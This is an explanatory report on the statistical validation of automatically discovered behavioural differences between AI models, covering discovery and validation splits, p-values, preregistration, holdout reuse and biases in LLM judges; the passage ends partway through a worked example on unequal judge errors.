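# Testing Automatically Discovered Differences Between AI Models on Held-Out Data

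## What is being tested, and why proposals need a test

Model diffing is the use of software to find and describe differences in how AI models behave. Most of the work concerns language models, which write a response to a piece of text called a prompt. A company about to replace one version of a model with another wants to know what will change for its users, and an outside auditor may too. The usual method is to run a fixed set of evaluations, each of which measures one ability or tendency. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that such a set can detect only what its designers thought to measure. When they compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their software found that the preview release used tables more often than the stable one, an undocumented change. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in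 0.7% of the stable release's responses and 13.9% of the preview's.

The same software also produces false descriptions that read just as well as the true ones. Telling the two apart is a statistical problem, and explaining it requires a few terms.

### The procedure and its terms

A comparison is between two *model groups*, each of which is a single model or several models that share a trait, such as a training method. Both groups respond to prompts, and the researcher splits the responses into a *discovery set* and a *validation set*. A *proposer*, which is a language model or some other system, reads the discovery set and writes hypotheses about how the groups differ. The proposer never sees the validation set, which the researcher uses only to test hypotheses that are already written down.

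A *hypothesis* here is always a claim that some property appears more often in the responses of one model group than in those of the other. A *property* is a statement that is true or false of a single response, such as "asks a clarifying question." "Is the more curious of the two models" is not a property, because nobody can check it against a single response. The *judge*, a person or a language model, decides whether each validation response has the property. The *rate difference* is the share of one group's validation responses that have the property, minus the share in the other group.

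This report uses the following example throughout. A proposer reads some responses from groups A and B and writes that group A's responses more often include a clarifying question about what the user meant by a vague request. The judge labels 100 validation responses from each group and finds the property in 34 of group A's and 22 of group B's. The rate difference is 34% minus 22%, or 12 percentage points.

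Working systems differ from this scheme in their details. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), the proposer typically reads 20 pairs of responses, each pair written to the same prompt by a model before and after some modification. The judge then sees one held-out response at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it matches the behaviour hypothesised for one of the two models. Kempf and colleagues show their judge both responses to a prompt and ask which, if either, displays the behaviour more strongly. A yes-or-no label for each response is the simplest arrangement and makes the arithmetic easiest to follow.

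### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The 12-point gap could be due to chance, because the 200 responses are only a sample. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the prompts are a selection from all those that users might write, so a second round with new prompts and responses would give counts other than 34 and 22. Even two copies of the same model would seldom produce exactly equal counts. The *null hypothesis* is that responses in groups A and B contain clarifying questions at the same underlying rate, and that the gap arose by chance.

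The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the groups did not differ. In the example, suppose that the two groups had the same underlying rate and that we repeatedly drew 100 responses from each. The p-value is the share of those rounds in which the gap would be 12 points or more. A small p-value means that data like these would be rare if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually call a result *significant* when its p-value is no higher than a cut-off, most often 0.05. The cut-off is part of the study's design, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the data.

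A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so, as Greenland and colleagues explain, it cannot also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Many people misread a p-value of 0.03 in this way. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, or that the proposer's hypothesis has a 97% chance. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value is a statement about the data in relation to an explanation, not about the explanation itself.

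Professionals make this mistake too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results, with more than 15,000 participants in total. One study asked participants whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Among the statisticians and epidemiologists, 12.5% answered both questions correctly.

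An invented example shows the gap between the two readings. Suppose a proposer writes 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and a researcher tests each at the 0.05 cut-off. Suppose also that the test's *power*, the probability that it reaches significance when a difference of a stated size is real, is 50%. About 5 of the 10 true hypotheses will come out significant, and so will about 4.5 of the 90 false ones, because 5% of false hypotheses pass by luck. Nearly half of the significant results are then false, even though each has a p-value of 0.05 or less. If a better proposer writes 100 hypotheses of which 50 are true, the same test passes about 25 true hypotheses and 2.5 false ones, and the false share drops to 9%. The expected share of false hypotheses among those declared validated is called the *false discovery rate*. How far to believe a significant result therefore depends in part on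 how good the proposer was, and the p-value contains no information about that.

A p-value depends on assumptions besides the null hypothesis, including that the judge treats both groups alike, that the responses are independent, and that nobody chose the hypothesis because it did well on the validation set. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions, null hypothesis included, and does not show which one is false.

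Some recent methods use a different measure, the *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when there is no difference. A large e-value is therefore evidence of a difference. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains it through betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that there is no difference. If that hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the gambler will finish with $20 or more at most one time in twenty.

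### Where the procedure comes from

Researchers had language models write hypotheses before they applied the idea to AI models. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, wanted a short description of how any two collections of text differ. They gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with other texts gave them 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then checked each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and decided whether it fitted the text from group 1 better. The verifier had the same role as the judge in the scheme above.

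They scored each description by its classification accuracy:

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

Here x₁ is a random text from group 1 and x₀ is a random text from group 0. The function h equals 1 if the description fits x₁ better and 0 if it fits x₀ better. If the verifier finds that neither text fits better, the pair counts as ½. E is the average over all such pairs, so the score is the probability that someone who knows only the description could tell which text came from which group. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores ½, the same as a coin toss.

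For a yes-or-no property, this score always equals ½ plus half the rate difference, so the two carry the same information. In the running example, if we treat the observed rates as the true ones and draw one response from each group, the chance that only the response from group A asks a clarifying question is 0.34 × 0.78, or about 0.265. The chance that only the one from group B does is 0.22 × 0.66, or about 0.145. The remaining 0.59 are ties and count half, so the score is 0.265 + 0.295 = 0.56. Even if the 12-point gap is entirely real, a reader can use it to identify the source of a response 56% of the time.

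Zhong and colleagues tested their system on 54 pairs of text collections that people had already described. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no special training and no verifier came close to the human description, in its best five attempts, for 4 of the 54 pairs (7%). When the verifier ranked the same model's output, the number rose to 17. Training the proposer for the task raised the share to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%. A good part of the improvement therefore came from checking the descriptions against more text, without changing the model that wrote them. Ranking doesn't help, though, if all 60 candidate descriptions are useless.

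The same approach extended easily to comparing AI models, since a model's responses are also a collection of text. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a separate validation split and a p-value, and its 675 test problems already included comparing one language model's outputs with another's. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built *VibeCheck* specifically for pairs of language models. On real user conversations, it described Llama-3-70b as friendlier and funnier than GPT-4, and its descriptions together were enough to predict with 80% accuracy which of the two models had written a response. Pope and colleagues applied the method to single models before and after a modification, where the differences may be slight and false alarms matter more.

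### Why a plausible description is not evidence

A proposer reads only a small sample. Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave it five texts per collection, and *VibeCheck* gives it 20 prompts per round, in batches of five. Suppose groups A and B both ask clarifying questions in 28% of their responses. In a sample of 20 responses from each group, the two counts will still differ by at least four, or 20 percentage points, about one time in five. The proposer may also remark on length, tone, apologies, headings, jokes or anything else that stands out. Among 50 properties that each occur in 28% of both groups' responses, about ten would show a gap that large in the sample, and the proposer can describe any of those gaps accurately even though the groups themselves do not differ.

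The sample may also be unrepresentative. For some of their prompts, Zhong and colleagues picked the texts that a classifier most confidently assigned to one collection. This is a sensible way to help a proposer that can read only ten texts, but it makes the collections look more different than they are.

The request itself can also lead a proposer to report differences that don't exist. GPT-3 could hardly finish the sentence about group 0 and group 1 without naming a difference. Dunlap and colleagues instruct their proposer to "identify differences", and it lists five to ten each time. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) asked five language models to explain the regularity in series of numbers, some of which were random. Under the original instructions, the models called a random series random 13% of the time on average, and one of them never did. When the instructions expressly allowed that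 answer, the average rose to 76%. Number series are very different from chatbot responses, but the result suggests that a proposer's instructions should allow it to answer "no difference". This is easy to add, but proposals would still need testing, since the models found order in about a quarter of the random series even when they were allowed to call them random.

Pope and colleagues come closest to showing directly, on AI models, that a proposer can write as many hypotheses for a barely detectable change as for a large one. Their proposer writes one hypothesis for each topic in a bank of prompts, so a bank with 135 topics yields 135 hypotheses for any pair of models. For a model retrained on another model's reasoning, an average of 108 of the 135 passed the test on held-out responses. For a model modified to forget the Harry Potter books, none passed in any of three runs. This does not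 prove that all of those hypotheses were false, because a test can miss a small difference, and about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed for the same pair of models on a different bank of prompts.

Madras and colleagues, who measured false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for untested proposals, attribute the problem to confusing examples with patterns. An example is one response that has the property, and it can be genuine without establishing a pattern, which is a claim about rates. If three of the responses that a proposer read from group A asked a clarifying question and none from group B did, the hypothesis that group A asks more clarifying questions fits everything the proposer saw, and quoting the three responses will make it persuasive. But the quotations add no evidence, because the hypothesis came from those same responses.

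## Fixing the claim and setting validation data aside

Before the judge labels any validation response, the researcher has to decide on the exact claim, how to test it, and which responses to withhold from the proposer. These decisions don't take long, but a researcher who waits until the results are in to make them can unknowingly make a chance difference look like a finding.

### Writing the claim down

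Proposers often write comparisons instead of properties. D5, a system Zhong and colleagues built in 2023, compared well-liked Urban Dictionary definitions with other definitions and proposed that the well-liked ones were "more likely to include slang or colloquial terms". The researchers' software searched each hypothesis for comparative words and had GPT-3 rewrite it, in this case as "includes slang or colloquial terms".

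Rewriting doesn't fix every problem with a property. For reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Reviews of Delta will seldom have that property however rude Delta's staff are, so the airline's name must be removed. Other wordings seem clear until somebody applies them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "mentions people", which may or may not apply to "I woke up this morning", a sentence that mentions only one person. Similarly, in the running example, a response that ends "Would you like me to expand on this?" contains a question, but one that doesn't help clarify the request. The researcher can find such cases by trying the property on a few dozen discovery responses, then add a rule to cover them before anyone opens the validation set.

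Some hypotheses bundle several properties together. Pope and colleagues validated a hypothesis that a Llama model digressed, made sweeping or contradictory claims and occasionally endorsed problematic statements, while its retrained version reasoned step by step and stressed its ethical limits. A response can fit only part of this description, and no single response can show that a model does something occasionally. Pope and colleagues accept this limitation and take validation to mean that the description helps a judge tell the two models apart, not that every clause is accurate. A researcher who wants to know which clauses are accurate has to test each one separately.

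The claim should also state the situation it covers. One example from Madras and colleagues is how often a model's summaries exceed 100 words when a user asks about a famous novel. They prompt their system for this level of detail and filter out hypotheses that lack it.

The researcher next fixes the direction, the test and the threshold. In the running example, where 34 of group A's responses and 22 of group B's contain a clarifying question, the p-value is about 0.03 if the researcher counts only gaps in the predicted direction and about 0.06 if they count gaps in either direction. Both choices are legitimate, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. A researcher who first looks at which group is ahead, then counts only gaps in that direction, has a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 5%.

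A preregistration is a dated public record of such choices, made before data collection. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that also covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge's instructions and the treatment of refusals. The last item is easy to overlook, but if ten of group A's 100 responses are refusals that contain no question, dropping them raises the group's rate from 34% to 38%.

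Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule. Some gave strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models with matching results and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand.

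Vaccaro argues that the low cost of an experiment is a reason to preregister it, because low cost lets researchers try many versions and report one. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes as saying that preregistration has little obvious benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anybody can run it again. The reply is convincing where researchers have many choices to make, because rerunning the published version would only reproduce the choice that happened to work.

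### Same prompts, separate halves

A gap in the results should come from the models alone. Suppose two models ask a clarifying question after 60% of vague requests and 10% of clear ones. If half of the first model's prompts are vague but only a fifth of the second's are, the rates will be 35% and 20%, a 15-point gap between models that behave identically. Giving both models the same prompts prevents this.

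Decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words and when it stops, need the same treatment. A length limit, for instance, can cut off a question that one model tends to put at the end. Pope and colleagues use the same prompts and sampling method for both models, and criticise earlier systems, including *VibeCheck*, for not controlling the prompts explicitly. A company may reasonably prefer to compare two products with their default settings, as customers will use them, but the settings are then part of the claim.

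The researcher should assign each prompt, with all its responses, to either the discovery set or the validation set. Suppose a model answers each prompt four times and software assigns each response to one of the two sets at random. All four responses will land in the same set only one time in eight, so most prompts will appear in both. A model's answers to one prompt are often nearly identical. If a request to plan a birthday party happens to draw clarifying questions from group A, the proposer will read some of those answers and the rest will be in the validation set. The hypothesis will then pass partly because the validation responses are near copies of the ones it was based on. Pope and colleagues split by prompt for this reason. Kempf and colleagues use 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for discovery and a separate 500 for evaluation.

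Two prompts can be worded differently but mean much the same thing. Pope and colleagues group prompts by topic and draw both sets from the same topic, so their basic test covers only that topic. They then test each validated hypothesis on other topics. For the model retrained on another model's reasoning, with their largest set of topics, the judge's scores put a random pair of responses in the right order 74% of the time on the original topic and 69% of the time on other topics. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the difference carried over to other topics, which the split by prompt could not have shown. If a claim is meant to cover all requests, near-duplicate prompts should go on the same side of the split, and the validation prompts should span the full range of requests.

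*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) recommends splitting the data evenly between the discovery and validation sets by default. A larger discovery set allows subtler hypotheses but leaves less data for testing them precisely, and the researcher has to choose the split before knowing which property will need testing. The choice matters less when there is plenty of data. For a study of 113,424 consumer complaints, the paper puts 10% in the discovery set and 90% in the validation set. Someone comparing AI models can usually generate more responses, so a larger discovery set need not shrink the validation set.

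### Why reuse misleads

Suppose that a proposer writes 60 hypotheses, all of them false, and that each property occurs in about half of both groups' responses. A researcher scores all 60 on the same 100 responses per group. Chance alone gives each gap a standard deviation, the typical size of its distance from zero, of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. If the properties are independent of one another, the largest of the 60 gaps will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above zero. The best hypothesis will therefore show a gap of about 16 points, with a p-value near 0.01 if the researcher ignores the other 59. The gap is really there in those 200 responses. But on 100 new responses per group the same hypothesis has an expected gap of zero, because the new responses played no part in its selection.

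A researcher who wrote down all 60 hypotheses beforehand can correct for their number, but this is much harder when each hypothesis depends on the results of the one before. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger with simulated data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 20,000 cases 10,000 random attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no method could predict the label of a new case more than half the time. They put 10,000 of the cases in a holdout set, their term for a validation set. Then they looked for attributes that appeared to correlate with the label in both halves of the data and combined the best 500 into one predictor. It was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, so even a large validation set can give misleading results when it is reused.

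Rewording a hypothesis has the same effect, though it feels more innocent. For example, "asks a clarifying question" might show a gap of only 4 points. The researcher reads the validation responses, notices that group A's questions tend to come last, and changes the property to "ends with a clarifying question". The gap grows to 9 points. Limiting the property to questions about the user's purpose brings it to 13. Each change may be sensible, but the researcher chose it after reading those validation responses, so they have become discovery data. If ten rewordings were independent of one another, a false hypothesis would have a 40% chance of reaching p = 0.05 at least once. Rewordings of one idea overlap, so the true figure is lower by an unknown amount.

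Egami and colleagues met this problem in their own work. They asked 1,000 people what the government should do with a man who had entered the United States illegally, and used software to sort the written answers into topics. After applying the topics to the test half, they saw that some of their labels were wrong. Correcting the labels at that point would have destroyed the value of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 people, excluding anyone who had taken part before. Two members of the team then independently labelled the new topics using only the training half, before anyone looked at the test half.

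They also identify a more basic problem. When the same texts supply both the categories and the measurements, a different sample would have produced different categories. The study then has no fixed quantity to estimate, so the usual calculations of error are meaningless. A p-value for a proposer's hypothesis has the same problem if both come from the same responses.

### A third split or new responses

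The simplest remedy is to hold back a third set of prompts from the start. If the researcher finds a better wording for the claim after seeing results on the first validation set, they can treat that set as discovery data, finalize the new wording and test it once on the third set. The drawback is that each set can be used for validation only once.

Dwork and colleagues devised a way to reuse one holdout set for more questions. The researcher never sees the holdout data, but sends questions about it to a program called Thresholdout. For each question, the program compares the average answer in the training set with the average in the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the researcher learns only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.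 *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that returns only a yes or no for each hypothesis.

Even without the software, a validation set stays usable for longer if the researcher learns less from it. A researcher learns much less from a colleague who holds the data and reports only "passed" or "failed" than from a folder of labelled responses. The formal guarantee, however, is of little use at the scale of most model comparisons. Under the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, keeping the answers to 60 questions within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, takes more than a million holdout items. Those constants are very cautious, and the program worked in their experiment with 10,000 items, but that doesn't show it would work with 100.

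These steps are usually unnecessary for AI models because new responses are cheap. Egami and colleagues had to find 1,000 more people, whereas Pope and colleagues put the cost of writing and testing a hypothesis at about nine cents. The new responses should come from new prompts, because rerunning the old ones changes only the random variation in the models' wording and keeps any peculiarities of the prompts. One method from Madras and colleagues does this, using half its queries for discovery and the rest, which are new, for testing.

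Because new responses are easy to generate, a researcher can keep retesting a false hypothesis until one test succeeds. After 20 rounds, the chance that at least one reached p = 0.05 is 64%, even if every round used fresh data, so the record has to include every round. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration cannot protect research on a released model, because the researcher can run and revise the analysis at any time. The remedy in its title, registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, would suit a claim about a developer's training methods but not a company's choice between two existing models.

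Madras and colleagues' DISCO method limits the information available to the search as it runs. In its standard form, the component that picks the next hypothesis receives the earlier hypotheses, how often the system has tested each one and a rough band for the evidence so far, but never the responses. Madras and colleagues write that it is still an open question whether similar guarantees are possible when researchers reuse data or modify hypotheses.

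### The D5 study

Zhong and colleagues' 2023 study of D5 is an early example of the whole procedure. It used 675 pairs of text collections, with an average of about 17,000 texts per collection. The researchers gave the system half of each collection and reserved the other half for validation.

For each pair, GPT-3 read samples from the discovery half and wrote 60 hypotheses. The researchers had trained a smaller language model, Flan-T5, to imitate human ratings, and it then judged the hypotheses on texts from the same half. The system discarded every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001 and repeated the process in the opposite direction. This left 3,296 "discoveries".

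The filter was useful, although it was not an independent test. On 300 artificial problems with known answers, D5 with GPT-4 as its proposer found the right answer 27% of the time when it reported the hypothesis with the best machine score, compared with 8% when it picked one at random.

Human labels were too expensive to collect for all 3,296 discoveries, so the researchers picked 21 by hand. They wanted discoveries that were relevant, typical of possible uses, easy for non-experts to judge, and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 validation texts. Three crowd workers rated from 0 to 1 how certain they were that each text had the property described in the discovery, and the researchers compared the average ratings for the two collections. The labels cost about $1,500, or about $70 per discovery. Thirteen of the 21 discoveries passed at a p-value cut-off of about 0.07, set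 with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which corrects for testing many hypotheses.

Here are five of the 13, with the machine's results from the discovery half beside the human results from the validation half:

| Property, and where it was more common | Machine difference | Machine p-value | Human difference | Human p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants (Obama's speeches, against Trump's) | 0.35 | 2 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
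| Mentions lack of legroom (reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary, against Air Canada's) | 0.38 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Mentions children or family (women's happy moments, against men's) | 0.11 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| Discusses coronavirus (headlines from 2020, against 2019) | 0.27 | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| Uses vivid imagery to convey a feeling (one cluster of poems, against the rest) | 0.45 | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 0.09 | 0.02 |

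The p-values in the first row differ by almost 70 orders of magnitude, and sample size accounts for a good part of that. The human difference of 0.16 is about 3.7 times its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. The machine's difference of 0.35 is about 18 times its standard error, which is smaller because Flan-T5 could label far more texts. With the machine's standard error, a difference of 0.16 would have had a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁶. The rest of the gap comes from the machine's larger estimate.

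The difference measured from human ratings was smaller than the one from Flan-T5's in all 13 cases, averaging 0.12 against 0.29. Sample size cannot explain this, because a small sample makes a result less precise but is as likely to push it up as down. One likely reason is the change of labeller. Flan-T5 may have marked properties as present in texts where people did not, and people who were unsure gave middling ratings, which pull the two averages together.

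Reuse of the data is another possible reason, since the machine scored hypotheses on the same half that had suggested them. Chance variation in the texts can't have contributed much in the first row, because with so many texts the best of 120 false hypotheses would show a machine difference of only about 0.05. Reusing the machine's scores probably contributed more. Choosing promising discoveries from a list of 3,296 by those scores tends to favour hypotheses that the machine's errors supported. The validation step changed both the texts and the labeller, so these figures cannot separate the two effects. Running Flan-T5 on the validation half as well would separate them.

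The inflated machine scores also weakened the human test. The researchers had chosen the number of texts so that a difference as large as the one the machine measured would reach a p-value of 0.005, but only 8 of the 21 discoveries did. Some of those that failed may describe real differences that the test used too few texts to detect. The success rate of 13 out of 21 also can't be applied to the other 3,275 discoveries, because the researchers picked the 21 partly for their chances of passing.

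## Deciding which responses have the property

After fixing the claim and hiding the validation set from the proposer, the researcher must label whether each validation response has the property. Human labels are expensive, as the D5 study found, so most systems use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes directly affect the measured rate difference, and some can produce a convincing gap between two groups that behave identically.

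### Three kinds of label

In the simplest format, the judge reads one response and answers yes or no. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to compare Grok-4, a model from xAI, with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Their judge checked every response for each proposed property, and they compared the frequencies. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the others. This format gives a rate for each group, so researchers can use it to test claims about frequency, and they can add another model without relabelling the earlier models' responses.

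A yes-or-no label doesn't measure degree. A response with one clarifying question gets the same label as a response with five. If 95% of the responses in each group are friendly but one group's are much friendlier, the labels will hardly differ.

The judge can instead read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one that has the property more strongly. This captures differences of degree but loses the two groups' rates. Kempf and colleagues recover part of that information by reporting two figures. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge finds a difference in the behaviour, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the predicted model shows it more. When they compared a Qwen model with a version trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the retrained version gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. The predicted model's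 net lead, as a share of all pairs, is

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

or 3.4 points here. A behaviour that differed in every pair, and pointed to the right model 51.7% of the time, would have the same net lead. The first hypothesis describes something rare that only one model does, and the second a faint tendency that runs through everything, so a single score would hide the distinction.

A judge that has to choose between two responses can also pick a winner when there is no real difference between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models acting as judges gave the responses average scores that differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, and neither gap was significant. When the same judges had to choose, they still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. Letting the judge answer "neither" reduces this problem.

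The third format is a numeric score for each response, such as the 0-to-100 scale that Pope and colleagues use. Scores record how strongly a response shows the property without requiring a second response for comparison, but it is hard to say what a score of 60 means. Judges may also use only a small part of the scale. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that two of their ten judges gave at least 81% of their ratings at two neighbouring points of a 7-point scale. A finer scale may not help, since Pope and colleagues got nearly the same results with a 0-to-10 scale. A researcher also cannot convert a gap in average scores into a comparison of how many responses have the property, such as "34% against 22%".

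Studies differ on whether judges are more reliable when they score responses or when they choose between two. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had four judges assess 12 systems. When the judges scored responses from 0 to 5, the variance from their disagreements about particular systems was about as large as the variance between systems. When they chose between two responses, it was about a hundredth as large. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave judges responses with irrelevant features that the judges tended to like. Choices between two responses flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for scores. Both results can be true, because judges may agree with one another when they share a bias toward the same irrelevant feature.

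These studies asked which response was better, which is a vaguer question than whether a response contains a clarifying question. For a claim about how often something happens, yes-or-no labels are the best default because they measure that frequency directly. Choices and scores suit claims about degree, such as "is friendlier", and need different statistical tests.

### Keeping the judge blind

If a judge is told where a response came from, its rating may reflect the source instead of the text. Chae and colleagues isolated this effect by having judges rate sets of 20 one-sentence story ingredients that language models had picked from a list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. They labelled each set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points on the 7-point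 scale, regardless of which model had made the selection, and all ten judges' scores moved in that direction. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) used real model names and found larger effects. The name Claude raised scores, the name Gemini lowered them, and false names shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points.

A response's source is even more informative in a test of a proposer's hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts which group has more of the property. If the judge is told that group A's responses contain more clarifying questions and can see which responses are from group A, it may decide unclear cases to fit that prediction. The judge should therefore receive only a description of the property and one shuffled list of both groups' responses, with any mention of the responding model's name removed.

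A judge can favour its own answers even when the names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. All eight models favoured themselves, and on average a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this gap by 0.09 positions.

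In Chae and colleagues' blind test, by contrast, this self-preference disappeared once they allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded the two judges whose scores barely varied. This is probably because a list of ready-made ingredients contains no familiar prose for a judge to favour. Real responses do contain such prose, so Ansari and colleagues' result is the better guide here. Wording the property precisely may not remove the bias, since Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no criteria. A researcher should pick a judge from outside both model groups and, if possible, from a different developer.

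### VibeCheck's panel of judges

*VibeCheck* combines several of these precautions. Dunlap and colleagues test "vibes", which are scales such as "formal to friendly". Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, read both models' responses to a prompt. Each judge gives 1 if the first model's response is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are similar or the scale does not apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score becomes 0 if the order changes its verdict. The software averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so if one judge gives 1 or −1 and the other gives 0, the final score is the nonzero one.

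Reversing the order of the responses addresses position bias. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the response in the first position had an average advantage of 8.6 points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of its stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places.

*VibeCheck* then applies two filters. The first is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

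kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The software drops any vibe with a kappa below 0.2, which is a low threshold. Two judges who each say yes half the time would agree on 50% of responses by chance, and they need to agree on only 60% to reach 0.2.

The second filter drops vibes whose average score is below 0.05. Suppose the judges compare 100 pairs and call 40 of them ties. Even if the models do not differ, the average will be at least 0.05 in one direction or the other about half the time. Pope and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they criticised *VibeCheck* for lacking statistical validation.

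The choice of judges was also awkward in the comparison of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4. One judge was one of the models being compared, and the second judge came from the developer of the other model. Their biases might have offset each other, but the procedure didn't guarantee it.

Later systems kept the language-model judge but changed its task or the analysis of its answers. Jiang, Dunlap and colleagues switched to yes-or-no labels, which made it easy to compare one model with nine others. Kempf and colleagues still had the judge choose between two responses, but they measured frequency and accuracy separately. Pope and colleagues had the judge score one response at a time, then tested the scores for statistical significance.

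Adding judges to a panel helps less than the number of votes suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a ten-judge panel at about 3.5 independent judges, and found that varying the model family or the style of the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors. High agreement is therefore a sign that the judges understand the property in the same way, and they may still all be wrong.

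### Equal errors in both groups

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its *sensitivity* is the share of responses with the property that it labels yes. Its *specificity* is the share of responses without the property that it labels no, so 1 − specificity is its false-positive rate. The yes labels come from both kinds of response:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

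Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from this equation. It can be rearranged as

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the first term is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

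Suppose the true rates in the running example are 34% and 22%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The factor is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. On average, the judge will report rates of 33.8% and 25.4%, so the true gap of 12 points shrinks to 8.4.

The number of responses needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so shrinking the gap to 0.7 of its true size multiplies the number by 1/0.7², or roughly two. The increase is larger for rare properties, because false positives outnumber the true cases. With true rates of 5% and 2%, the same judge would flag 13.5% and 11.4% of responses, and the test would need between six and seven times as many responses as with perfect labels.

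However, equal errors do not create false findings. If the true difference is zero, the expected observed difference is also zero, so the p-value remains valid. The errors do reduce statistical power, which the researcher can recover by using more responses.

### Unequal errors

More responses make matters worse when the judge's errors differ between the groups. Suppose that both groups ask a clarifying question in 20% of their responses, and that the judge finds 90% of these in either group. Group A's responses are longer and often end with an offer such as "Would you like me to expand on this?", which the judge sometimes mistakes for a clarifying question. Its false-positive rate is therefore 15% in group A and 5% in group B. The observed rates will be

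group A: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.30
group B: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22

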